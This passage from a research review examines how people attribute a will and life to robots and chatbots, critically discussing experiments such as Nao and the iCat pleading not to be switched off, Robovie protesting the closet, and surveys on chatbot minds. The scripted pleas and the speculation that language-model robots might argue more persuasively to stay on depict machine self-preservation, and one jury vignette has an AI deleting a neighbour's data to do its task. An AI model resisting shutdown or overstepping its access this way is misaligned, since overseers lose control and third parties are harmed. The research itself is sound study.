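One explanation is that the students had pictured the peanut as a living character. Michaelov, Coulson and Bergen (2023), in *Can Peanuts Fall in Love with Distributional Semantics?*, offer another. Words such as "singing" and "crazy about her" may be enough to make "in love" expected, whatever a reader pictures. The researchers ran the original 60 stories through six Dutch language models, which had learned only from text how likely a word is to follow others. Without the story, all six models gave "salted" and its equivalents a higher probability than "in love".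 With the story, two of them reversed the order, as the students had, and in the other four the difference disappeared. Van Berkum (2008) had argued that such effects cannot be reduced to associations between single words. That may be true, but a language model's predictions also depend on much more than single words.

Under either explanation, people can understand talk about a lifeless thing's feelings within a fraction of a second without changing their minds about what is alive. When a robot says it dislikes the dark and wants to stay on, its words create a small story, and an owner who then remarks that it "wants company" may only be continuing that story. Unlike the peanut, however, the robot is real, and its owner has to decide what to do about it when the story ends.

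### A third category, or a new meaning for "alive"

All these accounts deal with a few seconds or minutes in one person's life. People who live with talking machines for years might divide up the world differently. Kahn, Reichert and colleagues (2011) suggest in *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* that personified robots may represent a new basic category of being. As Weisman explains the proposal, adults today may treat robots as exceptions to the division between animate and inanimate, while children who grow up with them may form a third category, perhaps "social technology", at the same level as animals and artefacts.

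*Delineating the Hybridity of Robotic Artifacts* identifies three framings in people's impressions of robots they had watched on video: products for use, social actors and animate entities. These framings could merge, so that a robot came across as an object with intent.

Weisman doubts that this calls for a new category. Germs, plants and spirits have always been hard to classify, so robots are not the first borderline case. She suggests that people also ask which causes affect a thing. They may think that goals and memories drive a robot's behaviour but that illness and growth have no effect on it. They could then credit a robot with wants and deny that it is alive, without inventing a third kind of being. If Kahn is right, the owner would think it a badly framed question whether her robot is alive, and the closest of the four outcomes to her view would be a will without life.

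The developmental psychologist Susan Carey described how children rebuild an existing category. She argued that young children understand animals mainly through what they do and want, and only later develop a separate understanding of how bodies work. In Weisman's example of such a change, a child who learns that food fuels processes inside the body can see what animals have in common with plants, and may then form the idea of a *living thing* that covers both. That idea helps her see that plants and animals both reproduce.

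Before this change, a child who thinks that a robot wants to stay on will also call it alive. Afterwards, she can think that it wants to stay on without thinking that it is alive. Children's difficulties with plants support this account, as does their growing certainty that robots are not alive. But even three-year-olds can use biological cues to separate animate from inanimate things, so their idea of life can't consist only of wants. The account also explains how the meaning of "alive" changes, but not why adults who have made the change are still reluctant to credit a robot with free will.

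### The right kind of body

An essentialist would explain this reluctance by saying a real desire needs the right kind of body. Psychologists use "essentialism" for the intuitive belief that living things have an inborn, unchangeable essence. Berent (2023) argues in *The "Hard Problem of Consciousness" Arises from Human Psychology* that people locate this essence in the body, and she tested a consequence of that idea.

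Berent began with a philosophers' thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Most people feel that Mary changes profoundly when she first sees colour, and some philosophers take this as a sign that experience is beyond the physical. Berent suspected instead that seeing colour strikes people as transformative because it seems so bodily, whereas knowledge seems separate from the body. In five experiments, people judged whether seeing something or knowing something would transform a person and whether it would show up in her brain. They considered an experience transformative only if it seemed to occur in the body, and the more bodily it seemed, the greater the transformation they expected.

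Berent asked about consciousness in human beings, not about machines or desires, so applying her work to a robot's desires is an extrapolation. If people think of wanting as they think of seeing, they should doubt that a thing without a living body can really want anything, but have less trouble believing that it knows things.

Jimmy is a problem for this extrapolation because most people accepted that this metal robot could see. They may have thought that having a camera was enough of a body for seeing. If so, a battery might be enough of a body for wanting to recharge, and being alive would not matter. Berent also holds that people intuitively separate minds from bodies, for instance when they expect someone's knowledge and beliefs to survive death. People who think of desires that way would have no reason to require a body for them.

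If people believe that desire requires a living body, a robot's owner will deny that it has a will or is alive, however well it argues. She would accept both only if she came to think that something inside the robot was alive.

### How to tell the accounts apart

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the questions studies ask rather than in how people think. Koban and Banks, who reanalysed six studies with 967 participants, distinguish between rating a robot's mental capacities and saying outright that it has a mind. Any test of these accounts has to use the same wording throughout when it asks about will and life.

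The table shows what each account predicts when a machine says what it wants. Any two accounts differ in their predictions for at least one of the observations in their rows.

| Account | Will and life both denied | Will and life both granted | Will granted, life denied | Will denied when asked, but respected | Observation that would support it over its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media equation | – | – | – | Yes | People respect the wish even if it never predicts what the machine does, and deny the will just as firmly when rushed |
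| Intentional stance | – | – | If people mean "wants" literally | If they mean it as shorthand | People stop speaking of wishes once these no longer help them predict the machine |
| Two processes | – | – | Possibly at first | After reflection | More people grant a will when they have to answer at once |
| Selective attribution | At first | – | After reasoning | – | Fewer people grant a will when they have to answer at once |
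| New category | – | – | Nearest match | – | People who grew up with social robots choose "in between" when asked whether one is alive |
| Rebuilt idea of "alive" | – | Young children | Older children and adults | – | Children who learn how bodies work stop calling the robot alive but still say it wants things |
| Essentialism | Yes | If its body seems alive | – | – | The same plea earns more credit for a will if the machine contains living tissue |

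The media equation and the two-process account are the easiest to confuse because both predict that the owner will hesitate to switch the robot off and later deny that it wanted anything. An experimenter who timed the hesitation and gave a questionnaire afterward could get the same data under either theory. To distinguish them, she would have to stop some participants while their hands were on the switch and ask at that moment whether the robot wanted anything.

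## Robots that ask not to be switched off

Several research teams have presented people with a robot that objects to what someone is about to do to it. Horstmann and colleagues ran their experiment at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. Their results cover 85 people, nearly all of them students, who answered questions only after deciding whether to switch the robot off.

### Ten minutes with Nao

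The participants thought they were helping to test a new algorithm. Each spent about ten minutes alone with the robot Nao, first planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The experimenter claimed to be unable to see or hear the participants, but was secretly choosing Nao's replies.

Horstmann and colleagues independently varied whether the robot Nao was sociable and whether it objected to being switched off, which gave them four groups. In the two sociable groups, Nao said that it had once eaten a pizza as big as itself and was looking forward to its birthday. In the other two, it kept to the task, with replies such as "You prefer pizza. This worked well. Let us continue." At the end, a voice from the loudspeakers told every participant that the data needed time to save and that they could switch off the robot if they liked.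 In one sociable group and one task-focused group, Nao then said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" It added that it was scared it would "not brighten up again".

Of the 43 people who heard the robot Nao ask not to be switched off, 13 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no such plea. How Nao had behaved earlier made no significant difference to this choice, but it did affect how long people hesitated before reaching for the switch.

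| Average hesitation in seconds | Nao objected | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a sociable conversation | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| After a task-focused conversation | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Both together | 10.0 | 4.7 |

Horstmann and colleagues measured these times from when Nao finished speaking, so the length of the plea does not inflate them. They left out the people who never tried to switch the robot off, who were presumably the most reluctant.

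The 14.4-second average is less reliable than it looks. The published averages imply that it comes from 14 people, whose times had a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds. Since nobody can hesitate for less than zero seconds, a spread that wide means a few people waited very long and most were much quicker. The difference from the sociable group is statistically significant, but two or three slow people may account for much of it.

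### From hesitation to a will

Horstmann and colleagues had predicted that people would hesitate longest before switching off the Nao robot when it was sociable and also objected, because it would already have shown preferences and experiences of its own. Their suggestion that Nao suddenly seemed to have a will came only after the results differed from this prediction.

If people hesitate because they see a will in the machine, they should have hesitated most over the sociable robot that asked to stay on. It had talked about its likes and dislikes for ten minutes before asking, yet people waited only about a second longer than they did for a sociable robot that made no such request. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that these people were used to Nao's personal remarks by then and had already found an explanation for them. That is plausible, but if so, surprise caused the long delay in the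 other group, whether or not anyone there saw a will.

All the participants wrote down why they had acted as they did and what they had thought and felt, but the published analysis covers only the reasons of the 14 who left the robot on. Eight of them felt sorry for it because it was afraid, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wanted to see whether it would go on interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. The 14 people gave 22 reasons in total, so some of those who mentioned the robot's will may also have pitied it.

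One woman explained her decision by saying, "Because Nao said he does not want to be switched off". She may have believed that Nao wanted to stay on, or she may only have been reporting what it said. A man wrote that he would have felt guilty about doing something to Nao "against his will", which sounds more like he believed Nao had a will.

The six people who mentioned Nao's will are the experiment's best evidence that anyone thought the robot had one. But they cannot explain the hesitation, because they did not try to switch the robot off and the timings include only people who did. The published results do not show what the timed participants were thinking while they hesitated.

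People who hesitated to switch Nao off may simply have been curious. Those with strongly negative attitudes to robots hesitated no longer when Nao objected than when it was silent. Technology enthusiasts seemed to hesitate longer than others when it objected, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that these enthusiasts may have waited to see what the robot would do next.

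Some participants may also have been unsure what the experimenter wanted. When Horstmann and colleagues asked whether the announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, the average answer was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (request) to 5 (free choice). Participants who took it as a request had a reason to switch Nao off regardless of what they thought of its wishes.

Of the 43 people who heard Nao's plea, 30 switched the robot off or tried to. They may not have believed that it wanted anything, or they may have believed it did and overruled it, as a father overrules a child who doesn't want to go to bed. The plea changed what some people did, but it is unclear whether it did so by making them see a will in Nao.

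### How to separate will from pity and surprise

Nao's plea expressed a wish and a fear, and it came without warning. An experimenter could separate the effects of these three features by changing one at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Explanation it tests | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nao abruptly sings a line of a song and asks for nothing | Surprise | People hesitate as long as they do after the plea |
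| Nao says it is scared of the dark but does not ask to stay on | Pity | People leave it on as often as they do after the plea |
| Nao calmly says it would like to stay on and mentions no fear | Respect for a wish | People leave it on as often as they do after the plea |
| Nao says that its manufacturer would like users to leave it on | Respect for the robot's *own* will | People mostly ignore the request |
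| The experimenter says that either choice is fine | Doubt about what is allowed | The plea no longer makes people hesitate |

The version with the manufacturer comes closest to testing whether people think the robot has a will of its own. The request is the same, but it openly comes from the manufacturer. If people grant it just as often, they are responding to the request and not to a will they see in the robot.

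Even then, the experimenter would have to ask each participant whether Nao wanted anything and whether it was alive. Horstmann and colleagues propose a different comparison for future work, between switching off a robot and switching off an ordinary device that does not interact. This would be a useful baseline, but a robot and a desk lamp differ in so many ways that it could not show whether people treated the robot differently because they credited it with a will.

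### A robot that begged everyone

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) reports an earlier experiment in which a robot begged every participant not to switch it off, and the researchers varied how it had behaved beforehand. The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut shuts it down. The robot, called the iCat, is 38 centimetres tall and can move its eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. Participants spent eight minutes as its partner in Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden combination of colours. The iCat made either clever or poor suggestions, and either asked politely whether it could make one or insisted that it was its turn.

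The participants knew from the start that they would have to switch the robot, an iCat, off after the game, and that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the instruction over a walkie-talkie, the iCat began to plead with them. To switch it off, they had to turn a dial, which gradually slowed the robot's speech until it stopped.

Everyone in Bartneck and colleagues' experiment switched the robot off. Forty-nine people took part, but the researchers analysed only 38, mainly because a software error had given seven people the same puzzle repeatedly. On average, people took 34.5 seconds to switch off a robot that was both clever and agreeable, 17.7 seconds if it was agreeable but not clever, 15.3 seconds if it was clever but disagreeable, and 11.8 seconds if it was neither. Only eight people met the clever and agreeable robot, and the researchers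 ask readers to treat the results with great care.

These times include the seconds that the iCat spent pleading, so they cannot be compared directly with Horstmann and colleagues' times, but the direction of the effects can. An agreeable manner made people slower to switch off the iCat, while a sociable one made them quicker to switch off an objecting Nao. One possible reason is that, as far as the participants knew, switching off the iCat destroyed a helpful partner for good, whereas nobody had said that Nao would lose anything.

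Bartneck and colleagues conclude that intelligent robots seem more alive, reasoning that switching off a robot would not matter if it did not seem alive. But people also hesitate before deleting ten years of photographs, which they don't think are alive. The instructions gave participants a similar reason to hesitate over the iCat. The researchers asked participants in a questionnaire how intelligent the robot was and how enjoyable the game had been, but not whether the robot was alive or wanted anything. They used hesitation to measure how alive the robot seemed, so it cannot also show that people hesitate because a robot seems alive.

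Everyone's obedience does not show that they thought the robot had no will, either. Horstmann and colleagues describe another experiment in which Bartneck's team repeated a study by the psychologist Stanley Milgram with a robot. In Milgram's studies, an experimenter told participants to give a student increasingly strong electric shocks. The student only pretended to receive them and begged to be released. In the version that Bartneck's team repeated, 40 per cent of participants had given a human student the maximum shock. With the robot, all of them did, although they showed compassion for it and felt uncomfortable. The robot evidently mattered less to participants than a person did. But the 40 per cent who gave a human student the maximum shock surely knew that a human being has a will.

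### Robovie in the closet

We learn most about belief from robot experiments in which researchers question participants in detail. In *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) interviewed 90 children in the United States for 50 minutes each, with 30 children at each of the ages nine, twelve and fifteen. The children had just spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie showed them corals in an aquarium, played a guessing game with them and asked for a hug, which nearly all of them gave.

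In the middle of the game, an adult came in and told Robovie that it had to go into the closet. Robovie replied that this wasn't fair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The adult said that Robovie was just a robot and that being fair didn't matter to it. "But it does matter to me," Robovie answered. At the closet door, it said that it was scared of being alone in the dark. Hardly any of the children spoke up, but in the interview 54 per cent said that it had not been all right to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98 per cent) would have objected to putting a person there, and none would have objected to putting a broom there.

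| Answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| Robovie was interested in the aquarium | 90% | 73% | 63% | 76% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |

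Most children took Robovie's complaint seriously, and 88 per cent agreed that it was unfair to stop its turn. Yet few thought that Robovie had a right to its freedom. These views are compatible, since many people think that a dog has wishes and that someone can own it. Children were more protective when Kahn and colleagues told them a story about aliens who find robots but no humans on Earth. In that case, 72 per cent said that it would be wrong to store Robovie in a warehouse for a few years.

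The interviewers also asked whether Robovie was a living being. Fourteen per cent of the children said yes, 48 per cent said no, and 38 per cent would not choose, often because they thought it was something in between. One child said, "He's like, he's half living, half not." Kahn and colleagues take this as support for their idea of a new category of being, although these children had spent only fifteen minutes with the robot.

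The same children answered both questions, so the totals can be used to test whether people credit only living beings with a will. Seventy-six per cent thought that Robovie was interested in the aquarium and 48 per cent said that it was not living, so at least 24 per cent, or about 22 of the 90 children, must have said both. Of those who credited Robovie with an interest, fewer than one in five can have called it living without qualification. That share is far smaller than in Nigam and Klahr's study, but the children there were much younger, had seen only a photograph, and could not answer "in between".

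Children who said that Robovie was interested in corals were not quite crediting it with a will, and some may only have been repeating what it had told them about its long-standing interest. Most did think that Robovie was acting for itself. When an interviewer mentioned another child who thought that a person at a computer was controlling it, 81 per cent disagreed. A person was in fact controlling it, but their answers show that they did not attribute its behaviour to someone else in the building. They may still have thought that a programmer had decided everything beforehand.

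The psychologist Herbert Clark argues that people who treat robots socially are joining in a kind of play, much as theatregoers can be absorbed in *King Lear* without mistaking the actor for a king. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children kept to their views for most of an hour, even when pressed for clearer reasons. They also cite a study by Rachel Severson, a member of their team, who asked children aged seven and ten whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog but not about the dinosaur. This is good evidence that many children are sincere when they say a robot has feelings, but it does not show that they are equally sincere when they say it has wishes.

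The interviews cannot show whether the protest made any difference, because every child saw Robovie protest. The children might have credited it with feelings after the hug and the game alone. The protest may also have suggested some of the answers, since Robovie had just told the children that its treatment was unfair and that its feelings were hurt.

The interviews also do not show whether older children break the pattern more often. The fifteen-year-olds credited Robovie with less of a mind than the younger children did, but Kahn and colleagues do not give the answers about life by age. If the older children were also surer that Robovie was not alive, the number who said it had an interest but was not alive could have been higher or lower than among the younger children.

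When the researchers grouped children with similar answers, they found eight who were strongly protective of Robovie although they credited it with little mental life. They averaged 10.3 out of 14 on the moral questions and 1.6 out of 4 on the questions about its mind. They resemble the woman who says that a robot wants nothing but leaves it running anyway. Eight children are too few to show how common this is, and some may have had another reason for protecting Robovie, such as the waste of crushing an expensive machine.

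### Protests against orders, and later experiments

Robots can also protest against orders, as in studies by Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University. Such a protest need not express fear for the robot's own future, so it is less likely to work by making people pity something that seems about to die.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) compared a small humanoid robot with one that did not look human. In the initial results, the robot's appearance had no significant effect on how people responded to its protest or on how much agency they credited it with. The experiment was small, so it may have missed a real difference. If the result holds up, a machine does not need a human shape for its objection to influence people. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) then considered whether people had been responding to the sound of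 a voice, and reports evidence that a protest has to be in words but need not be spoken aloud.

In Hungary, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, studied what people do when a robot and a person ask for different things. According to Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, the robot asked people not to turn it off, and those with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to agree, while those with negative attitudes were more likely to turn it off. This fits Horstmann and colleagues' finding that their robot's plea did not slow down people who disliked robots. A conflicting instruction also leaves less doubt about what the human wants than an offhand "if you would like to". But people held these attitudes before the experiment, and those who like robots may be more willing to credit one with a will, or may just enjoy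 doing what it asks more.

*Ember-robot interakciók egyes pszichológiai aspektusai*, a thesis from the University of Debrecen, emphasises confusion instead. It suggests that users who do not know how a robot works may misjudge its behaviour and intentions if it has human-like features. To study this, its author had a Nao robot make an unexpected appeal to people's empathy that was unrelated to the situation. A person who hesitates after such an appeal may not yet have formed a view of the robot.

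In Oberlender and Erel's own experiment, participants readily talked about life and death even though the robot had not asked for anything. Forty students spent about two minutes sorting screws while an industrial robot arm leaned towards them and appeared to watch. They then pressed a button to turn it off. For some, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally would. For the others, the arm slowly folded in on itself before the power went off.

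All the students described the arm's last movement in human or animal terms. Most of those who saw the motors cut out spoke as if it had died, and most of those who saw it fold up said it had gone to sleep. The students also rated the arm as more animate, intelligent and likeable if it had folded up. They spoke this way even though the arm never expressed a wish, so similar language after a robot's plea would not show that the plea had made the robot seem alive. The students may not have meant it literally, because they were describing a movement that the researchers had designed to look like falling asleep, or one that happened to look like a collapse.

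Oberlender and Erel also write that participants in the study by Horstmann and colleagues tended to attribute more human-like traits to the robot when it objected. Horstmann and colleagues reported no such result, because they excluded the questionnaire about these traits from their analysis.

### Which outcomes these experiments could detect

The table shows which of the four outcomes each experiment could have revealed.

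| Experiment | Evidence on will | Evidence on life | Outcomes it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Written reasons, published only for people who left Nao on | Animacy ratings, not analysed | Respect for the wish, but not whether the same person denies the will |
| Bartneck and colleagues | None | None apart from hesitation | Reluctance to switch the robot off, which fits several outcomes |
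| Kahn and colleagues | Questions on interests and feelings, but not on wants or choices | A direct question | All four, if interests stand in for a will and moral judgements for respect |
| Oberlender and Erel | None | Animacy ratings and spontaneous remarks | None of the four, only whether the robot seems alive |

Briggs and his colleagues collected agency ratings that could identify people who give way to a robot while crediting it with little agency, but the ratings can't show whether those people think the robot is alive. Őrsi and colleagues' finding is about who grants the robot's request, so by itself it can show that people respect a wish, but not what they believe about it.

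Nao, the iCat and Robovie were also limited to pleas that researchers had planned in advance, and a hidden person controlled the robots. If a participant had asked Nao why it wanted to stay on, it could have given only a prepared answer, whereas a robot running a language model could produce a new one. If Baker and colleagues are right, sensible answers should persuade some of the people who ignored a single scripted sentence.

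A robot that uses a language model to talk would be harder to study, because no two participants would hear quite the same thing. An experimenter could keep the plea fixed and let the model answer only the questions that follow. She could then compare these participants with others whose robot repeats the plea whatever they ask. If participants leave the robot that answers questions on more often, she will still need to ask whether they thought it had a will or just enjoyed its company.

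## Surveys and experiments on chatbots

A person who talks to a chatbot sees no face, movement or switch, so she can judge whether it wants anything only by its words and by what others have told her about it. In recent studies, American adults readily credit the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT with knowledge and reasoning, but give them low ratings for free will and feeling. They do so even though the models can write fluently about wishes, which might be expected to make people credit them with a will more than they would a robot that makes one scripted plea.

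### Planning, self-control and blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) questioned 199 American graduates who had just acted as jurors in imaginary court cases about harm involving AI. The last four questions, taken from Ladak and colleagues, were about the chatbots the graduates used in their own lives. They rated, on sliders from 0 to 100, how far these chatbots can plan and work towards goals, control themselves, feel pain and feel pleasure. Two-thirds gave the chatbots exactly 0 for both pain and pleasure.

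Nguyen and colleagues used the answers on planning and self-control to predict blame and do not report the averages. They do report how consistent each pair of answers was, and these figures imply a correlation of about 0.43 between planning and self-control and about 0.85 between pain and pleasure (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between pain and pleasure is high partly because so many people answered 0 to both. The lower correlation between planning and self-control suggests that many people thought a chatbot more capable of one than of the other. They may have thought, for example, that a chatbot can draw up a sensible revision timetable but lacks the self-control to disagree with its user.

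Neither question is about whose goals the system works towards. The jurors' verdicts are slightly more relevant to that, because the jurors had to divide fault between the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI system and the system itself. In one story, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to speed up his website, and it deletes his neighbour's business records to make room on the server they share. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks on both of their stories, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one.

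Some of these jurors treated the system as acting for itself. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company. Another gave it 35 per cent but added that it could delete the files only if the company's settings allowed it to. Only the first juror clearly looked no further than the system for the source of the act.

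The jurors then learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they had to divide the fault again without it. One juror reasoned, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the system, the user's or the victim's share also went up. If the jurors had thought of the system as an extension of the company, the system's share should have gone to the company.

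This is weak evidence that people see a machine's acts as its own. A juror who scales up the three remaining shares to total 100 will raise everyone's share without any view of where the machine's act came from. Only 26 of 95 verdicts gave the user or the victim more than such scaling would. The user had also set the system to work, so a juror who shifted its fault to him may have thought the system was acting for him.

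Jurors who blamed the AI system more credited real chatbots with only slightly more planning and self-control, and the correlation of 0.12 could be due to chance. The two questions on agency measured it imprecisely, but correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.15. Another limitation is that the jurors rated chatbots they knew after judging invented ones. Still, if blame depended heavily on believing that the machine could plan, the correlation should have been stronger. A juror's readiness to blame an AI system is therefore poor evidence that she credits it with a will.

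### Five minutes about a companion

A short video can change what people say about a chatbot's mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults who knew little about AI to four groups. One group watched a video that explained language models as machines that predict words. The second watched a video that presented them as tools and gave tips for using them, the third watched one that presented them as companions, and the fourth watched nothing. Everyone then rated language models on forty mental capacities, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Most of the capacities came from the list Weisman and colleagues used for beetles and robots.

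Chen and colleagues used factor analysis to sort the capacities into three groups, which they informally call cognitive, emotional and physiological. Free will and intentions fell into the emotional group, along with beliefs and self-awareness.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | The other three groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
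| Emotional capacities, including free will and intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

Half a point is a fair amount for a video of less than five minutes. Judging by the published margins of error, it is roughly two-thirds of the standard deviation between participants. But the companion group's average for emotional capacities was still close to the bottom of the scale. The average could have risen because everyone moved up by half a point, from a firm no to a slightly less firm one, or because one person in eight moved up by four points and came to believe that language models have such capacities. Only in the second case would many people think that a chatbot has a will.

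These are also averages over different capacities, so they do not show how much the video raised ratings of free will. A participant who came to think that a language model was self-aware would have raised the average without attributing any wishes to it.

The result does not show an effect of how chatbots talk, because a narrator described the language models and no chatbot spoke for itself. In the companion video, the narrator compared a language model to a good friend who cares about the user and "wants to know you even better", and he called language models "social and intelligent beings". That video also showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed a box. Any of these details could have raised the ratings.

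Participants may also have been repeating what they had heard. The instructions told those who had watched a video to answer from their experience and from "what you just learned in the video". Chen and colleagues left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, and the effect remained. That makes mere repetition unlikely, but people who have just been told that a language model is a caring being may also rate it higher on loosely related capacities that the video didn't mention.

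People who watched the machine video, which explained that a language model picks a likely next word, credited the model with about as much of a mind as people who watched nothing. Presumably most of them already thought of it as a machine, so the video had no mistaken belief to correct. This would fit Baker and colleagues' view that people start by drawing a sharp line between agents and machines.

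In the ratings of language models, free will was grouped with thoughts and beliefs, apart from bodily states, whereas Weisman and colleagues found it grouped with hunger and pain. This difference may have arisen only because almost everyone gave language models the lowest rating for bodily states. Ratings that barely vary can hardly rise and fall with ratings of anything else, including free will. The new grouping therefore doesn't establish that people have begun to think of a will that needs no body, which is what breaking the pattern would require.

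### The same videos nine months later

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities, including free will and intentions. The companion video had much the same effect as before. Across all the groups, the average for the five emotional capacities barely moved, from 2.14 in November 2024 to 2.19, while the average for the five cognitive ones fell from 5.58 to 5.22. (Both are higher than the averages in the table because they cover fewer capacities.)

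Language models improved in those nine months, but people did not become more willing to credit them with free will, intentions and the like. The fall in the cognitive ratings is harder to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. The two samples also differed, because the researchers excluded people who said they knew a lot about AI from the first and people who used it more than twice a week from the second.

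The second experiment also tested whether the videos affected behaviour. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions after seeing ready-made answers from a fictitious language model called Theta. They gave the same answer as Theta 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75.1 per cent after the machine video, 74.4 per cent after the tool video and 75.8 per cent after no video. The rates were similar, so the companion video did not make people follow Theta more often, even though it made language models seem to have more of a mind. However, people who had watched the machine video were less likely than the others to agree with Theta when it contradicted itself.

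Accepting Theta's answer about jellyfish is very different from doing what it wants, so this result is weak evidence about whether people would respect a chatbot's wish. It does show that ratings can change without a change in behaviour. The robot experiments suggested that, conversely, someone may grant a robot's request without crediting it with a will.

### "How they think and make the decisions they do"

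Journalists and engineers often write that a model "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that readers take this literally. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this with much smaller changes than those in the videos. They took published articles about language models and recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, and wrote two versions of each. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The two versions were otherwise meant to give the same information.

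Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one version or the other. The analysis covers 815 people, including 97 who read unedited articles warning of catastrophe. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which show how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can therefore support the hypothesis of no effect.

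When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the results favoured little or no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the thirteenth. The measures included how responsible the AI itself is for harm and whether people might lose control of it. Participants who read the warnings did, however, come away with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change.

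The evidence is thinner for language models alone. Seven of the 13 measures favoured no effect, but the results on the AI's own responsibility and on loss of control were inconclusive. These are the measures most likely to shift if readers start to see the model as something that acts for itself. One statement about control, for example, is that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems.

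Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and counted the words that treated the chatbot as human. Among people who had read a few pages about language models, the wording of those pages evidently did not affect how many such words they used. The data were about 18 times more likely if the wording made no difference than if it did.

Reading that a model "makes decisions" may have little effect because such phrases hardly suggest a will. Weisman and colleagues' participants did not group making choices with free will, so they would probably not think that a chess program that decides to give up a bishop has any wishes about the game. Saying that a model "wants" something might have a stronger effect, since ratings of other beings link desires more closely to feeling.

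These results do not contradict those from the videos. Chen and colleagues presented claims about language models that many viewers would not have believed beforehand, then asked about the models' minds. Hou and colleagues changed the style of a text but not its claims, and asked about responsibility, jobs and safety. They did not ask whether AI wants anything or has free will, so readers' views on that could have changed without affecting any of the 13 measures.

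A test of volitional wording would have to borrow from both experiments. One group might read that "the model wants to give a helpful answer" and another that "engineers trained the model to give helpful answers". Everyone would then rate the model's desires, intentions and free will separately. Because the second sentence both removes the word "wants" and mentions engineers, a third group could read that "engineers trained the model to want to give helpful answers". This would show whether people still credit the model with the want when they know that engineers trained it to have it.

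### Consciousness is a different question

Surveys about the minds of chatbots usually measure beliefs about consciousness, which is different from will. Someone dozing in a warm bath feels a good deal but wants nothing in particular, and a company can pursue a takeover without feeling anything. So a person who says that a chatbot feels nothing may still think that it has aims.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the surveys here, covers 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults, all surveyed in May 2024. The survey defines a system as having subjective experience if it perceives things and has feelings, such as pleasure or pain, from its own point of view. The definition does not include wanting or choosing.

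| Median estimate of the chance that AI has subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

The average estimates for 2024 were much higher than the medians, at 16 per cent for the public and 12 per cent for the researchers, so most people in both groups thought it very unlikely and a minority thought it quite possible. Dreksler and colleagues say this broadly agrees with earlier surveys, including one by Colombatto and Fleming in 2024, which found people sceptical about present systems but open to the possibility in future ones.

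The wording of such questions affects how much doubt the answers seem to contain. The median member of the public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI has experiences, while two-thirds of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors chose 0 for both pain and pleasure. The jurors were not necessarily more sceptical, because they were asked about extent, and someone who thinks it very unlikely that a chatbot feels pain can reasonably answer that it feels none. Asked for a probability, the same person may well say 5 per cent, because few people like to call anything impossible. A researcher who counted every answer above zero as a "yes" would find many more believers by asking for a probability than by asking about extent.

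The survey questions most relevant to will were about how people should treat an AI system that certainly had subjective experience. Strong majorities of both groups agreed that such a system should be accountable for its actions and behave honestly and fairly. Both groups gave the least support to granting it autonomy, civil and political rights, or rights to things like energy and maintenance. Holding the system accountable suggests that people imagine it making choices, even though they were less willing to grant it autonomy.

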